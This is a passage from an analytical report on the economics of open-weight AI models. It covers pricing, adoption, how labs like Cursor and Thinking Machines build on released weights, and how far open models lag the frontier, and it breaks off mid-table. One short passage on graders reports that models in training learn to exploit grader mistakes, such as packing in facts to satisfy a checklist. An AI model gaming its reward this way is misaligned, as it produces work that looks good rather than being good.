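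Publishing the weights may still have helped DeepSeek's app indirectly. Developers could test R1 and write about it, which gave the company publicity that a little-known Chinese start-up would have struggled to buy. A phone maker or telecom company can also host an open model on its own servers, without relying on DeepSeek's capacity or on DeepSeek staying in business. Microsoft doesn't say how many African users reach the model through such companies. If most of them use DeepSeek's own app, the app's popularity in Africa is mainly evidence that free chatbots spread AI.

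Closed developers also offer free chatbots, so free access alone doesn't show that DeepSeek's users would otherwise have gone without one. The case that DeepSeek added users is strongest in countries where the American services are unavailable. Even there, its users might otherwise have found another Chinese chatbot or got around the restrictions. Most of its users in China probably would have, since the country has many domestic developers, but this is much less certain for users in Cuba.

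### Open models and closed prices

Open-weight models are usually much cheaper than closed ones. Two studies from 2025, one of them by Nagle and Yue, found that open models sold for 70% to 90% less than closed models of similar ability, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). Menlo's average prices for open and closed models in September 2026 differ by 81%, though Menlo did not match the models for quality.

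The discount is less reliable among the strongest models. At release, most hosts charged more for Kimi K3's input tokens than OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol's in October. Input prices are only part of the bill, and a model that needs more tokens to finish a job can cost more even at a lower price per token.

Open models' low prices don't show that closed developers cut theirs. If closed developers had to match open-weight prices to keep their customers, the gap would be small. A gap of 80% suggests that many customers stay for other reasons. Closed developers may still charge less than they would have without open competition, particularly for their smaller models, which are easier to replace. According to Björkegren, the other 2025 study, by Demirer and colleagues, found that open and closed models' shares of one marketplace moved with their relative prices and capabilities. That is a sign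 of competition, but it doesn't measure how much competition lowered closed prices.

Even a price cut soon after a major open release may have another cause. Newer chips and better software make models cheaper to run, and developers learn to match last year's large models with smaller ones. Closed developers also compete with each other, so Google would have reason to undercut OpenAI even if nobody published weights.

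Average prices are a particularly poor guide to whether releases add users or shift existing ones. The average price per token on Ramp fell in October 2026, but an average can fall without any seller changing a price. Suppose companies buy all their tokens from a closed model at $4 per million, then move a fifth of them to an open model at $0.50. The average drops 17.5%, from $4 to $3.30, even though neither model's price has changed.

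To add new users, a price cut also has to reach people who had stayed away because of price. Someone who hasn't tried a free chatbot won't start because tokens are cheaper. The new users are more likely to be companies that wanted to build AI into a product but couldn't do so profitably, and their customers, who may get an AI feature without choosing one.

### How developers might respond to openness

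Economists have studied when a developer gains from publishing more of its model and how that affects prices and use. In one analysis, openness can lead a developer to raise its price.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a market with three companies over two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to a model. A deployer, such as a company making a coding assistant, pays the incumbent's fee and spends effort adapting the model for its users. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at a low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

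At the start, the incumbent sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be with its weights, documentation and tools. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, so the deployer does more with it and the deployer's users use it more. But published tools and technical details also make the entrant's model easier to adapt later.

Experience works in the incumbent's favour. The more people use the application, the better the deployer gets at working with that particular model, and in the basic version none of this experience carries over to a rival. Once both developers charge the low fee in the second period and open their models fully, the deployer's cost of reaching quality *Q* is proportional to:

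- *Q*² / (1 + *k* × first-period use) if it stays with the incumbent
- *Q*² / (1 + first-period openness) if it switches to the entrant

Here *k* measures how much the deployer learns from use. The deployer stays with the incumbent if *k* times first-period use is at least the incumbent's first-period openness. The incumbent can therefore keep the deployer by publishing less, or by charging less so that the deployer uses the model more and learns more about it.

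Xu and colleagues name three strategies. With "Harvest", the incumbent opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the customer go. With "Defend", it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the customer. With "Dominate", it charges the low fee and can afford to be fairly open. Putting the paper's illustrative values into its formulas gives these results:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Incumbent's strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Use, period 1 | Use, period 2 | Model used in period 2 |
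|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | Incumbent's |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Incumbent's |
| 0.26, with full openness required | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant's |

The last two rows show what Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. When a government requires full openness, the incumbent can no longer keep its customer, so it drops the low fee and charges as much as it can while the customer is still there. Use falls by 42% in the first period and rises by only 4% in the second. Total welfare, which is the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, falls by about 3%.

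With these values, the trap occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the model allows. When *k* is 0.20, the same requirement nearly doubles use in both periods. In an extension where the deployer can take some of its experience to a new model, the trap can disappear.

The result also depends on the incumbent controlling the fee after it fully opens the model. Xu and colleagues have in mind a developer like Alibaba, which publishes Qwen and also charges to run it on its own cloud. But anyone with the weights can host Qwen, so if Alibaba quintupled its fee, as the incumbent does here, customers could switch to another host. The trap is therefore more plausible for a requirement to publish tools and documentation than for a release of weights under a permissive licence. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two models are about equally capable.

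The second analysis, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues' *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), examines regulation with a different pair of companies. A "generalist" builds a model and a "specialist" improves it for a particular field. They first bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then picks a level of openness from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. A regulator sets the level at which a model counts as open and a penalty for falling below it.

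Openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist but moves the cost of running the model from the generalist to the specialist. It also costs the generalist revenue, because it can't charge for what it gives away, though it gains some reputation. The specialist's best choice is to improve performance by

**½ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)**

where ω is openness, δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, and *c* is the cost of running the model. With an even split and a running cost of 0.01, the improvement is about 0.03 when openness is 0.1 and about 0.5 when the model is fully open.

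That formula doesn't include the model's starting performance, which helps explain the main result. A weak model that starts at 0.1 becomes about six times as good if the generalist opens it fully. A strong one that starts at 5 improves by only 10%, and its owner gives up a great deal of revenue. Developers of strong models therefore tend to keep them closed, while developers of weak ones may open them partly so that someone else will improve them enough to be worth paying for.

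When the model is weak, a well-chosen regulatory penalty can push the generalist to an openness level that leaves both companies better off, but when the model is strong, regulation can at most move money from the generalist to the specialist. If the penalty is too small for the openness required, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, so both companies lose and nobody gets a better model. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

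Kimi K3 fits this account poorly because Moonshot published its weights even though the model ranked near the top. One reason may be that Qiu and colleagues assume a fully open developer can't charge for use, whereas Moonshot sells access to K3 and the model's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with the company. Meta's behaviour appears to fit better, since it published the Llama weights through 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026.

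Neither analysis can provide the numbers missing from the adoption calculation. Xu and colleagues hold the number of users fixed and vary how much each one uses the application, so nobody in their model starts using AI. Qiu and colleagues measure how good the specialist's model becomes and include no rival developer that might cut its price. The two analyses are more useful as a warning that a developer's price and openness can change together, so the effect of publishing weights depends on what the developer and its competitors charge afterwards.

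### What bond markets did

Investors can gain or lose money depending on how AI changes the economy, so market prices might show whether they expect open and closed models to have different effects. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, tested this with yields on American government bonds, the annual return a buyer earns by holding them. He tracked yields from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed.

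By the end of that window, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones, relative to their trend. The difference is statistically significant. Björkegren got similar results when he dropped some of the releases or compared them with randomly chosen dates, although the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance. The models' performance, their distance from the frontier, and whether an open model came from China didn't explain the difference.

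The rise in yields could mean that investors expect open models to spread AI more widely and make everyone richer, or that they expect the models to make disaster more likely. Björkegren suggests, as one possibility, that more companies borrow to build with AI, which should raise interest rates. Theory also predicts higher rates if people expect a catastrophe, because they have less reason to save for a future that may not come.

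The releases may not have moved the bonds. Björkegren's method assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that affects yields, but a lot of other news can arrive in a window of 30 trading days. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply only a week later. With only 23 open releases, a few such coincidences could affect the result, though he found no single release that produced the pattern. He lists these alternative explanations himself. Even if the effect is real, it concerns what bond investors expect, which may have little to do with how many clinics or factories start using AI.

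### A study that could answer the question

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) found that studies of open-weight models' economic impact were limited. It inferred likely benefits from research on open science and open-source software, where the gains are large. That is a reasonable guess, but many people who could use an open-weight model can already use a free closed chatbot, so a release may add fewer new users than open-source software did.

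A better study would compare similar organisations that a release affects differently. Take 400 clinics that must keep patient records on their own computers and 400 that may use the cloud. A developer then publishes a model good enough to summarise medical notes on an office server. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Clinics | Using AI before the release | Using AI a year later | Rise |
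|---|---|---|---|
| Records must stay on site | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Cloud allowed | 30% | 34% | 4 points |

The growth in AI use among clinics that may use the cloud shows roughly how much use would have grown without the release. Subtracting it from the growth among the 400 clinics that keep records on site leaves 4 percentage points, so the release added about 16 clinics. This estimate is valid only if AI use would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, which the researchers could check by comparing them over several earlier years. If the release also lowered the price of closed models, more clinics that may use the cloud would have adopted AI, and the estimate would be too low.

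Researchers could measure the effect on prices separately, by tracking the list prices of closed models that suddenly face an open rival of similar quality and comparing them with those of closed models that don't. Both groups benefit from cheaper chips, so a larger price cut in the first group would point to competition from the open model. Finding out how many customers started using AI because of the cut would then require the closed developers' sales records or a trial that offers randomly chosen firms different prices.

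The effect of the weights on adoption is harder to separate from that of the free chatbot, because developers often launch both at about the same time. The best test is a model whose developer sells access first and publishes the weights later, since any jump in adoption after the weights come out is more likely to be due to them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 less than two weeks before publishing its weights. That gap is too short for most companies to finish a security review, let alone start using the model. A six-month gap would be long enough for a useful comparison.

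## How labs with little compute use other labs' weights

Harvey could train its legal model for about $1.3 million in chip rental because Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining. Proposition B depends on how close to the frontier a saving like that can bring a developer. A lab can also benefit from a release without building on the weights, by copying the model's design, training on its answers or using it as a research tool.

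| Route | What the second lab saves | What limits it | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the released weights | The pretraining run | The base model's size, design and gaps in knowledge | Yes |
| Copy the architecture and training recipe | Experiments that would have failed | The lab still pays for its own pretraining | No, a good technical paper is enough |
| Train on the model's answers | Writing or buying example answers | Mistakes and weak spots in those answers | No, but closed developers forbid it |
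| Use the model as a grader or test bed | API bills and full-size trial runs | The model's own judgement, and how well small tests predict large ones | For a test bed, yes |

### The cost of pretraining

Researchers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a short formula:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more for each one.

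Only active parameters count because most large open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a small part of the network. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

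A developer that starts from V3's weights skips this and pays only for further training. The estimates below compare the two costs, using these assumptions:

- A chip rents for $6 an hour, as in the Harvey estimate, and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second during training.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes 20,000 tokens in each attempt at a task. Writing takes two operations per active parameter per token, and training on the attempt takes another six.
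- The chip runs at a tenth of its training speed while the model is writing, because it spends much of the time waiting for data from memory.

| Training | Amount | Operations | Share of pretraining operations | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | $5.5 million |
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²³ | 6.8% | $370,000 |
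| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% | $370 |
| Small reinforcement-learning run | 1 million attempts | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.2% | $32,000 |
| Large reinforcement-learning run | 30 million attempts | 1.8 × 10²³ | 5.4% | $960,000 |

A small lab can therefore afford to adapt V3 for a narrow task, and even the large run costs less than a fifth of the original pretraining. These figures exclude staff, data, failed runs and the computers that run a coding model's training tasks.

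The pretraining run would use 2,000 chips for about 19 days, which many large companies could pay for. But they may lack trillions of tokens of good data and people who know how to keep such a run from going wrong. A developer that starts from released weights benefits from the original lab's data and expertise too, so it saves more than the cost of renting the chips.

### Cursor's coding models

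Anysphere built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but didn't say so when it launched the model in Cursor in March 2026. Users worked it out, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

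The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose and adapted its base model. The researchers tested candidates' knowledge of programming and ability to predict Cursor's own code, and also considered how efficiently each ran. They chose K2.5 and continued its pretraining on a large dataset consisting mostly of code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in a close imitation of Cursor and training favoured attempts that produced correct, concise code.

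The results below are percentages. The first figure for each model usually comes from a test in Cursor's own software, and the model's developer reported the figure in brackets. Opus's first Terminal-Bench score comes instead from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
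| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2's 25-point gain on CursorBench is the least reliable evidence here, because Cursor made that benchmark from its own engineers' work and Composer had trained in the same software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in public software projects, Composer 2 beat the score Moonshot had reported for K2.5 by less than a point. But it beat Moonshot's figure on Terminal-Bench by 11 points, so the extra training improved the model beyond Cursor's own tests.

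Composer 2.5, released in May, came closer to the frontier in coding. Cursor reports that the model scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, between GPT-5.5's 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.7's 80.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it matched Opus at about 69%, but GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%. Composer 2.5 uses the same K2.5 base as Composer 2, so the improvement came from Cursor's further training.

That training took far more compute than adapting a model usually does. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, leaving 15% for the base.

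The formula can convert those shares into rough operation counts. Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, starting from its earlier model K2, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report. If K2's own pretraining was about as long, the base took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in all. Cursor would then have added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5.

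At the chip price and training speed assumed earlier, reproducing the base would have cost about $10 million, while Cursor's own training for the two models cost roughly $29 million and $54 million. These estimates could be well off, because Cursor doesn't explain how it counted compute and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. But if the shares of compute are even roughly right, Cursor could have afforded to train a base of K2.5's size. The weights probably helped Cursor more by saving time and providing pretraining that another lab had already gotten to work.

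### National and regional models

Some developers with little prospect of competing at the frontier build on released weights to make a model for their own country. Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, another Japanese developer funded by Geniac, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, as did the makers of SEA-LION, Singapore's flagship model.

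Homeland Security Newswire gives no test scores for these models, so it doesn't establish how close any of them came to the frontier. Rakuten started from V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024, about 15 months before Rakuten's launch. Newer open-weight models had since overtaken V3. Further training could make V3 better at Japanese, but Rakuten would have needed much more to catch up with the best general models of 2026.

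These cases are good evidence that open-weight releases spread AI capability. Japan and Singapore got models they can run and modify domestically, without first building a lab able to pretrain one. The cases are weak evidence that such releases mainly help labs short of compute approach the frontier.

### Designs that one lab borrows from another

A lab that copies a model's architecture still has to pretrain its own model, but it can use its chips to train a design that already works instead of training several versions to find one.

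Chinese labs have borrowed from each other in this way. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, so that long documents take up less memory. Moonshot uses the technique in K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, describing code that Cursor's engineers wrote to speed up training on K2.5, calls the dimensions of the model's attention layers the "DeepSeek shapes". Moonshot's K3 still uses a version of the technique in some layers, alongside a newer method that Moonshot developed.

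K3 came closest to the general frontier of all the models in these cases. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally finished ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) adds that K3 lagged well behind the frontier in mathematics and cyber capabilities. DeepSeek's design can account for only part of K3's strength, since Moonshot changed much else and officials also suspect distillation from closed models.

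Moonshot has in turn published methods for others to copy. It says in *Kimi K3开放日* that changes to K3's architecture and training software make training 2.5 times as compute-efficient. If another lab could get the full benefit, it could train as good a model with 1,000 chips as it previously could with 2,500. Moonshot also released some of the software behind K3, including a program that it says processes prompts about 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as an existing open alternative on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

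A lab could use these methods even if Moonshot had kept the weights private, because the technical report and the software are separate from the weights. But a developer that publishes weights must also reveal the architecture, or nobody could run the model. It can still keep its training data and methods secret.

### Inkling and its Chinese teachers

Thinking Machines, the American start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first large model, Inkling, in July 2026. Accounts differ on how much it draws on Chinese models. According to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, Hugging Face listed it among American releases that are "built on top of Chinese AI models or leverage artifacts" from Chinese labs. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) says the company built Inkling from scratch.

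Thinking Machines' own statement supports Axios's account of the weights. The company says that it pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, and that the model's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". It then began post-training with synthetic data (example answers written by other models, including Kimi K2.5). Hugging Face's wording is broad enough to cover this, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that Inkling contains Chinese weights.

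Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's. At the assumed rates, that is about $18 million in chip rental, an expense Thinking Machines had even with Chinese releases available.

The synthetic data helped with the step after pretraining. A newly pretrained model is good at continuing text but often bad at following instructions or using tools. If it almost never completes a task, reinforcement learning has almost no successful attempts to learn from. If the model is first fine-tuned on another model's answers, some of its attempts succeed.

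Training on the Kimi data used only a small fraction of Inkling's post-training compute. Most went to reinforcement learning, which involved more than 30 million attempts. The Kimi data may still have helped a lot, since it may have saved months of writing answers by hand. Weijin Research (2026), in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, credits the data and DeepSeek's architecture with much of the speed of Inkling's development. To measure the data's effect, Thinking Machines would have to train a second Inkling without it and compare the two.

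The main advantage of training on an open-weight model's outputs may be that it is allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to train rival models, but Thinking Machines had a "legal path" through Kimi, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia argues that American labs should sell training rights to their own models so that Western developers don't have to train on Chinese ones.

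Price is a much smaller obstacle. At K3's API price of $15 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of example answers would cost $15,000. With the weights, a lab can also record the probability the teacher model assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities give the student model more information than the chosen token alone, and many APIs don't provide them.

Inkling ended up slightly ahead of K2.5 and well behind the frontier. On the 18 capability tests for which Thinking Machines lists scores for both models, Inkling beat K2.5 on 15. But Moonshot had already released K2.6, which beat Inkling on 11 of the 18. Claude Fable 5 beat it on all but one. A few of the scores show the gap:

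| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7% | 29.4% | 35.9% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software faults) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 58.6% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 71.3% | 84.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 36.9% | 38.7% | 68.3% |

Thinking Machines doesn't claim that Inkling is the strongest model, even among open-weight ones. It presents it as a base for customers to fine-tune.

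### Graders and test beds

In reinforcement learning, a program can score code by running tests on it, but a person or a model has to read a legal memo to score it. Harvey used a Kimi model to grade Tenet's work. A closed model might grade more accurately, but it would be expensive at Inkling's scale. Thirty million attempts of 20,000 tokens each come to 600 billion tokens, so at $3 per million, the reading alone would cost $1.8 million.

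A model in training also learns to exploit its grader's mistakes, so a weak grader can teach it bad habits, however little the grader costs to run. Thinking Machines found that a grader with a checklist could reward answers for packing in facts that might be relevant. The lab added a second grader that searched the web and penalised claims it couldn't support.

To check its training plan, Cursor used a small Qwen model to test whether more pretraining on code would still help after reinforcement learning, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Its researchers gave copies of the model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the extra pretraining earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning.

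The Qwen model has about 3 billion active parameters, roughly a tenth as many as K2.5, so each trial used about a tenth as much compute per token. The result also matters for proposition B, because if a better base model leads to a better final model after the same reinforcement learning, a lab that can't afford to pretrain gains from every stronger base that someone else releases. Cursor tested this on one model and one kind of work, so the effect may be less regular for others.

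### Why Moonshot lets others run K3

A lab short of chips can also gain by releasing its own weights. Training a model takes a large amount of compute once, but the compute needed for inference grows with the number of users.

Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions on July 19. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reported that demand over 48 hours had come close to the limit of Moonshot's capacity, and that there were complaints that K3 was slower than the leading American models. Moonshot reserved its existing chips for current subscribers and planned to let new ones in as it added more chips, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

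Eight days after the pause, Moonshot published K3's weights, so other companies could serve the model too. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that a release like this lets a company "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". American export controls restrict which chips Moonshot can buy, but an American host can run K3 on the latest chips.

How much releasing its weights costs Moonshot depends on how short of chips it is. Suppose it can serve 1 trillion tokens a month at an average of $4.20 per million, but customers want 3 trillion. If it keeps the weights private, it earns $4.2 million a month and can't meet the remaining demand. If it releases them, hosts could serve the other 2 trillion tokens at the same price, and a 10% share of their sales would bring Moonshot another $840,000 a month.

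If Moonshot later got enough chips to serve everyone, it would earn $12.6 million with private weights. If it had released the weights and the hosts kept their customers, it would still earn only about $5 million. The release cost Moonshot nothing while it lacked the chips to serve those customers, but once the shortage ended it would cost about $7.6 million in lost revenue. These numbers are invented and ignore the cost of running the chips, but they suggest why a lab might publish weights when it is small and stop once it has grown.

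K3's licence requires large hosts to sign agreements with Moonshot, which is trying to keep some of the income from hosting. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, think these agreements will probably include revenue sharing. They note that hosts of earlier Chinese models could keep money that might otherwise have gone to the developer. Requiring agreements also carries a political risk, because Washington can forbid American companies from signing contracts with Moonshot more easily than it can stop them downloading the weights.

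The licence is less restrictive for companies that build products. It exempts end-user products that confine the model to particular features, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. That exemption probably covers Harvey's legal assistant, so Harvey may not need an agreement.

Besides giving up sales, Moonshot can't withdraw the weights, and companies such as Cursor can use them to compete for its programming customers. Moonshot may also lose information about how people use the model. Cursor says it trains Composer on real users' interactions and releases improved versions several times a day. Moonshot can't easily train on the interactions of people who use K3 on another company's servers.

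Moonshot had reasons to accept these losses even before the shortage. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company switched to open weights, according to Graham and Xu. Later releases made the company known in the United States, and customers and investors followed. Moonshot has continued to publish weights since K3's success. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that it released those of K3.1 Pro in November.

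Moonshot needs more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train its next model, K4, which would be much larger than K3, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* (2026). Outside companies that host Moonshot's models don't directly help train K4, but they can free some of Moonshot's own chips for training by serving customers it would otherwise serve. Money from licences or investors can also pay for chips, if export controls allow Moonshot to get them.

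### Can a lab pass the model it builds on?

A model built on another lab's weights can outperform the original in a particular field, as Composer did in programming and Tenet did in legal work. Their developers knew which tasks their customers cared about and could build thousands of realistic exercises, whereas Moonshot had to make K2.5 and K3 useful for almost everything. Composer's reported gains are all in programming, so they don't show that it became a better general model. Heavy training on code may even have made it worse at other things.

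Inkling is the only broad model here that surpassed a released model it had learned from. Thinking Machines achieved this by doing its own pretraining, which took about twice as many operations as the estimate for K2 and K2.5 combined, so a lab with few chips couldn't do the same.

Reaching the frontier is harder than outperforming the base model, because closed models keep improving while the second lab works. Suppose a developer releases a base model that is six months behind the best closed model, and another lab spends three months training it further. That training has to make up nine months of progress to match the best closed model. Composer 2.5 came close in coding, at least on some tests, but none of the models covered here that another company built from released weights has come close in every area.

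It is also hard to say how much of Composer's success depended on K2.5. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had scored 44.2% on CursorBench, already above the unmodified K2.5's 36.0%. The jump to 61.3% therefore combined a new base with much new training. Cursor also had alternatives such as GLM-5, Zhipu's open-weight model, which scored 42.7% before any adaptation. Without K2.5, Cursor could probably have started from another base and ended up with a somewhat weaker model.

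Losing all strong open-weight releases would matter more. Sequoia Capital points out that products built on existing Chinese weights would keep working but gradually fall behind. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they have announced no decision. A lab that relies on releases can catch up quickly when a strong one appears, but it doesn't control when that happens.

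These cases support a narrower claim than proposition B. Released weights helped Cursor get close to the frontier in its own field sooner than it probably would have otherwise. But Cursor then used several times as much compute on further training as had gone into the base model, so its example is little evidence of what a lab with very few chips could achieve. Harvey used much less compute and improved K3 at legal work, while Rakuten started from a base model that was already far behind the frontier.

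Cursor stopped relying on an open base once it had access to more chips. After SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's developer, Anysphere, the two companies began training a much larger model from scratch on SpaceX's computers. The new model uses ten to twenty times as much compute as earlier Composer models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Cursor evidently thought that further training on the open K2.5 base would not produce as capable a model.

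## How close open-weight labs are to the frontier, and why

Cursor and Harvey built on models that Moonshot had pretrained. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which publish the strongest open weights, pretrain their own. In 2026 most estimates put their best models between three and ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured and how.

### How researchers count the months

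The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model released so far and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Epoch's earlier figure for the average lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

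ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient toward open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the estimated lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter rule. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Counting only these two closed models, the frontier passed K2.6's level five months before K2.6 came out. If no lab released a better open model for another month, the lag would grow to six months. Averaging the lag over every day includes this waiting time, which measuring it only on the day of release leaves out.

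Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Other models achieved most of that gain sooner, but the long interval is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate.

All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from how long open labs will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until they do it. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a GPT-5.4 model 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open labs will take to gain the other nine points.

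### What the measurements found

*How far behind are open models* measures the lag on 17 benchmarks by counting the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score level. The levels are usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. Across about 110 such measurements, open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

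The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best closed model for cyberattacks even when it was new. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. But two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and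 GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and the open models it tested had not matched them.

The American government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has generally found a larger gap. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier across all capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier. It had reached a similar verdict on Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, calling it the best Chinese model up to then.

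Lags measured more recently in particular fields are also longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

| Measured by | Subject | Open models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
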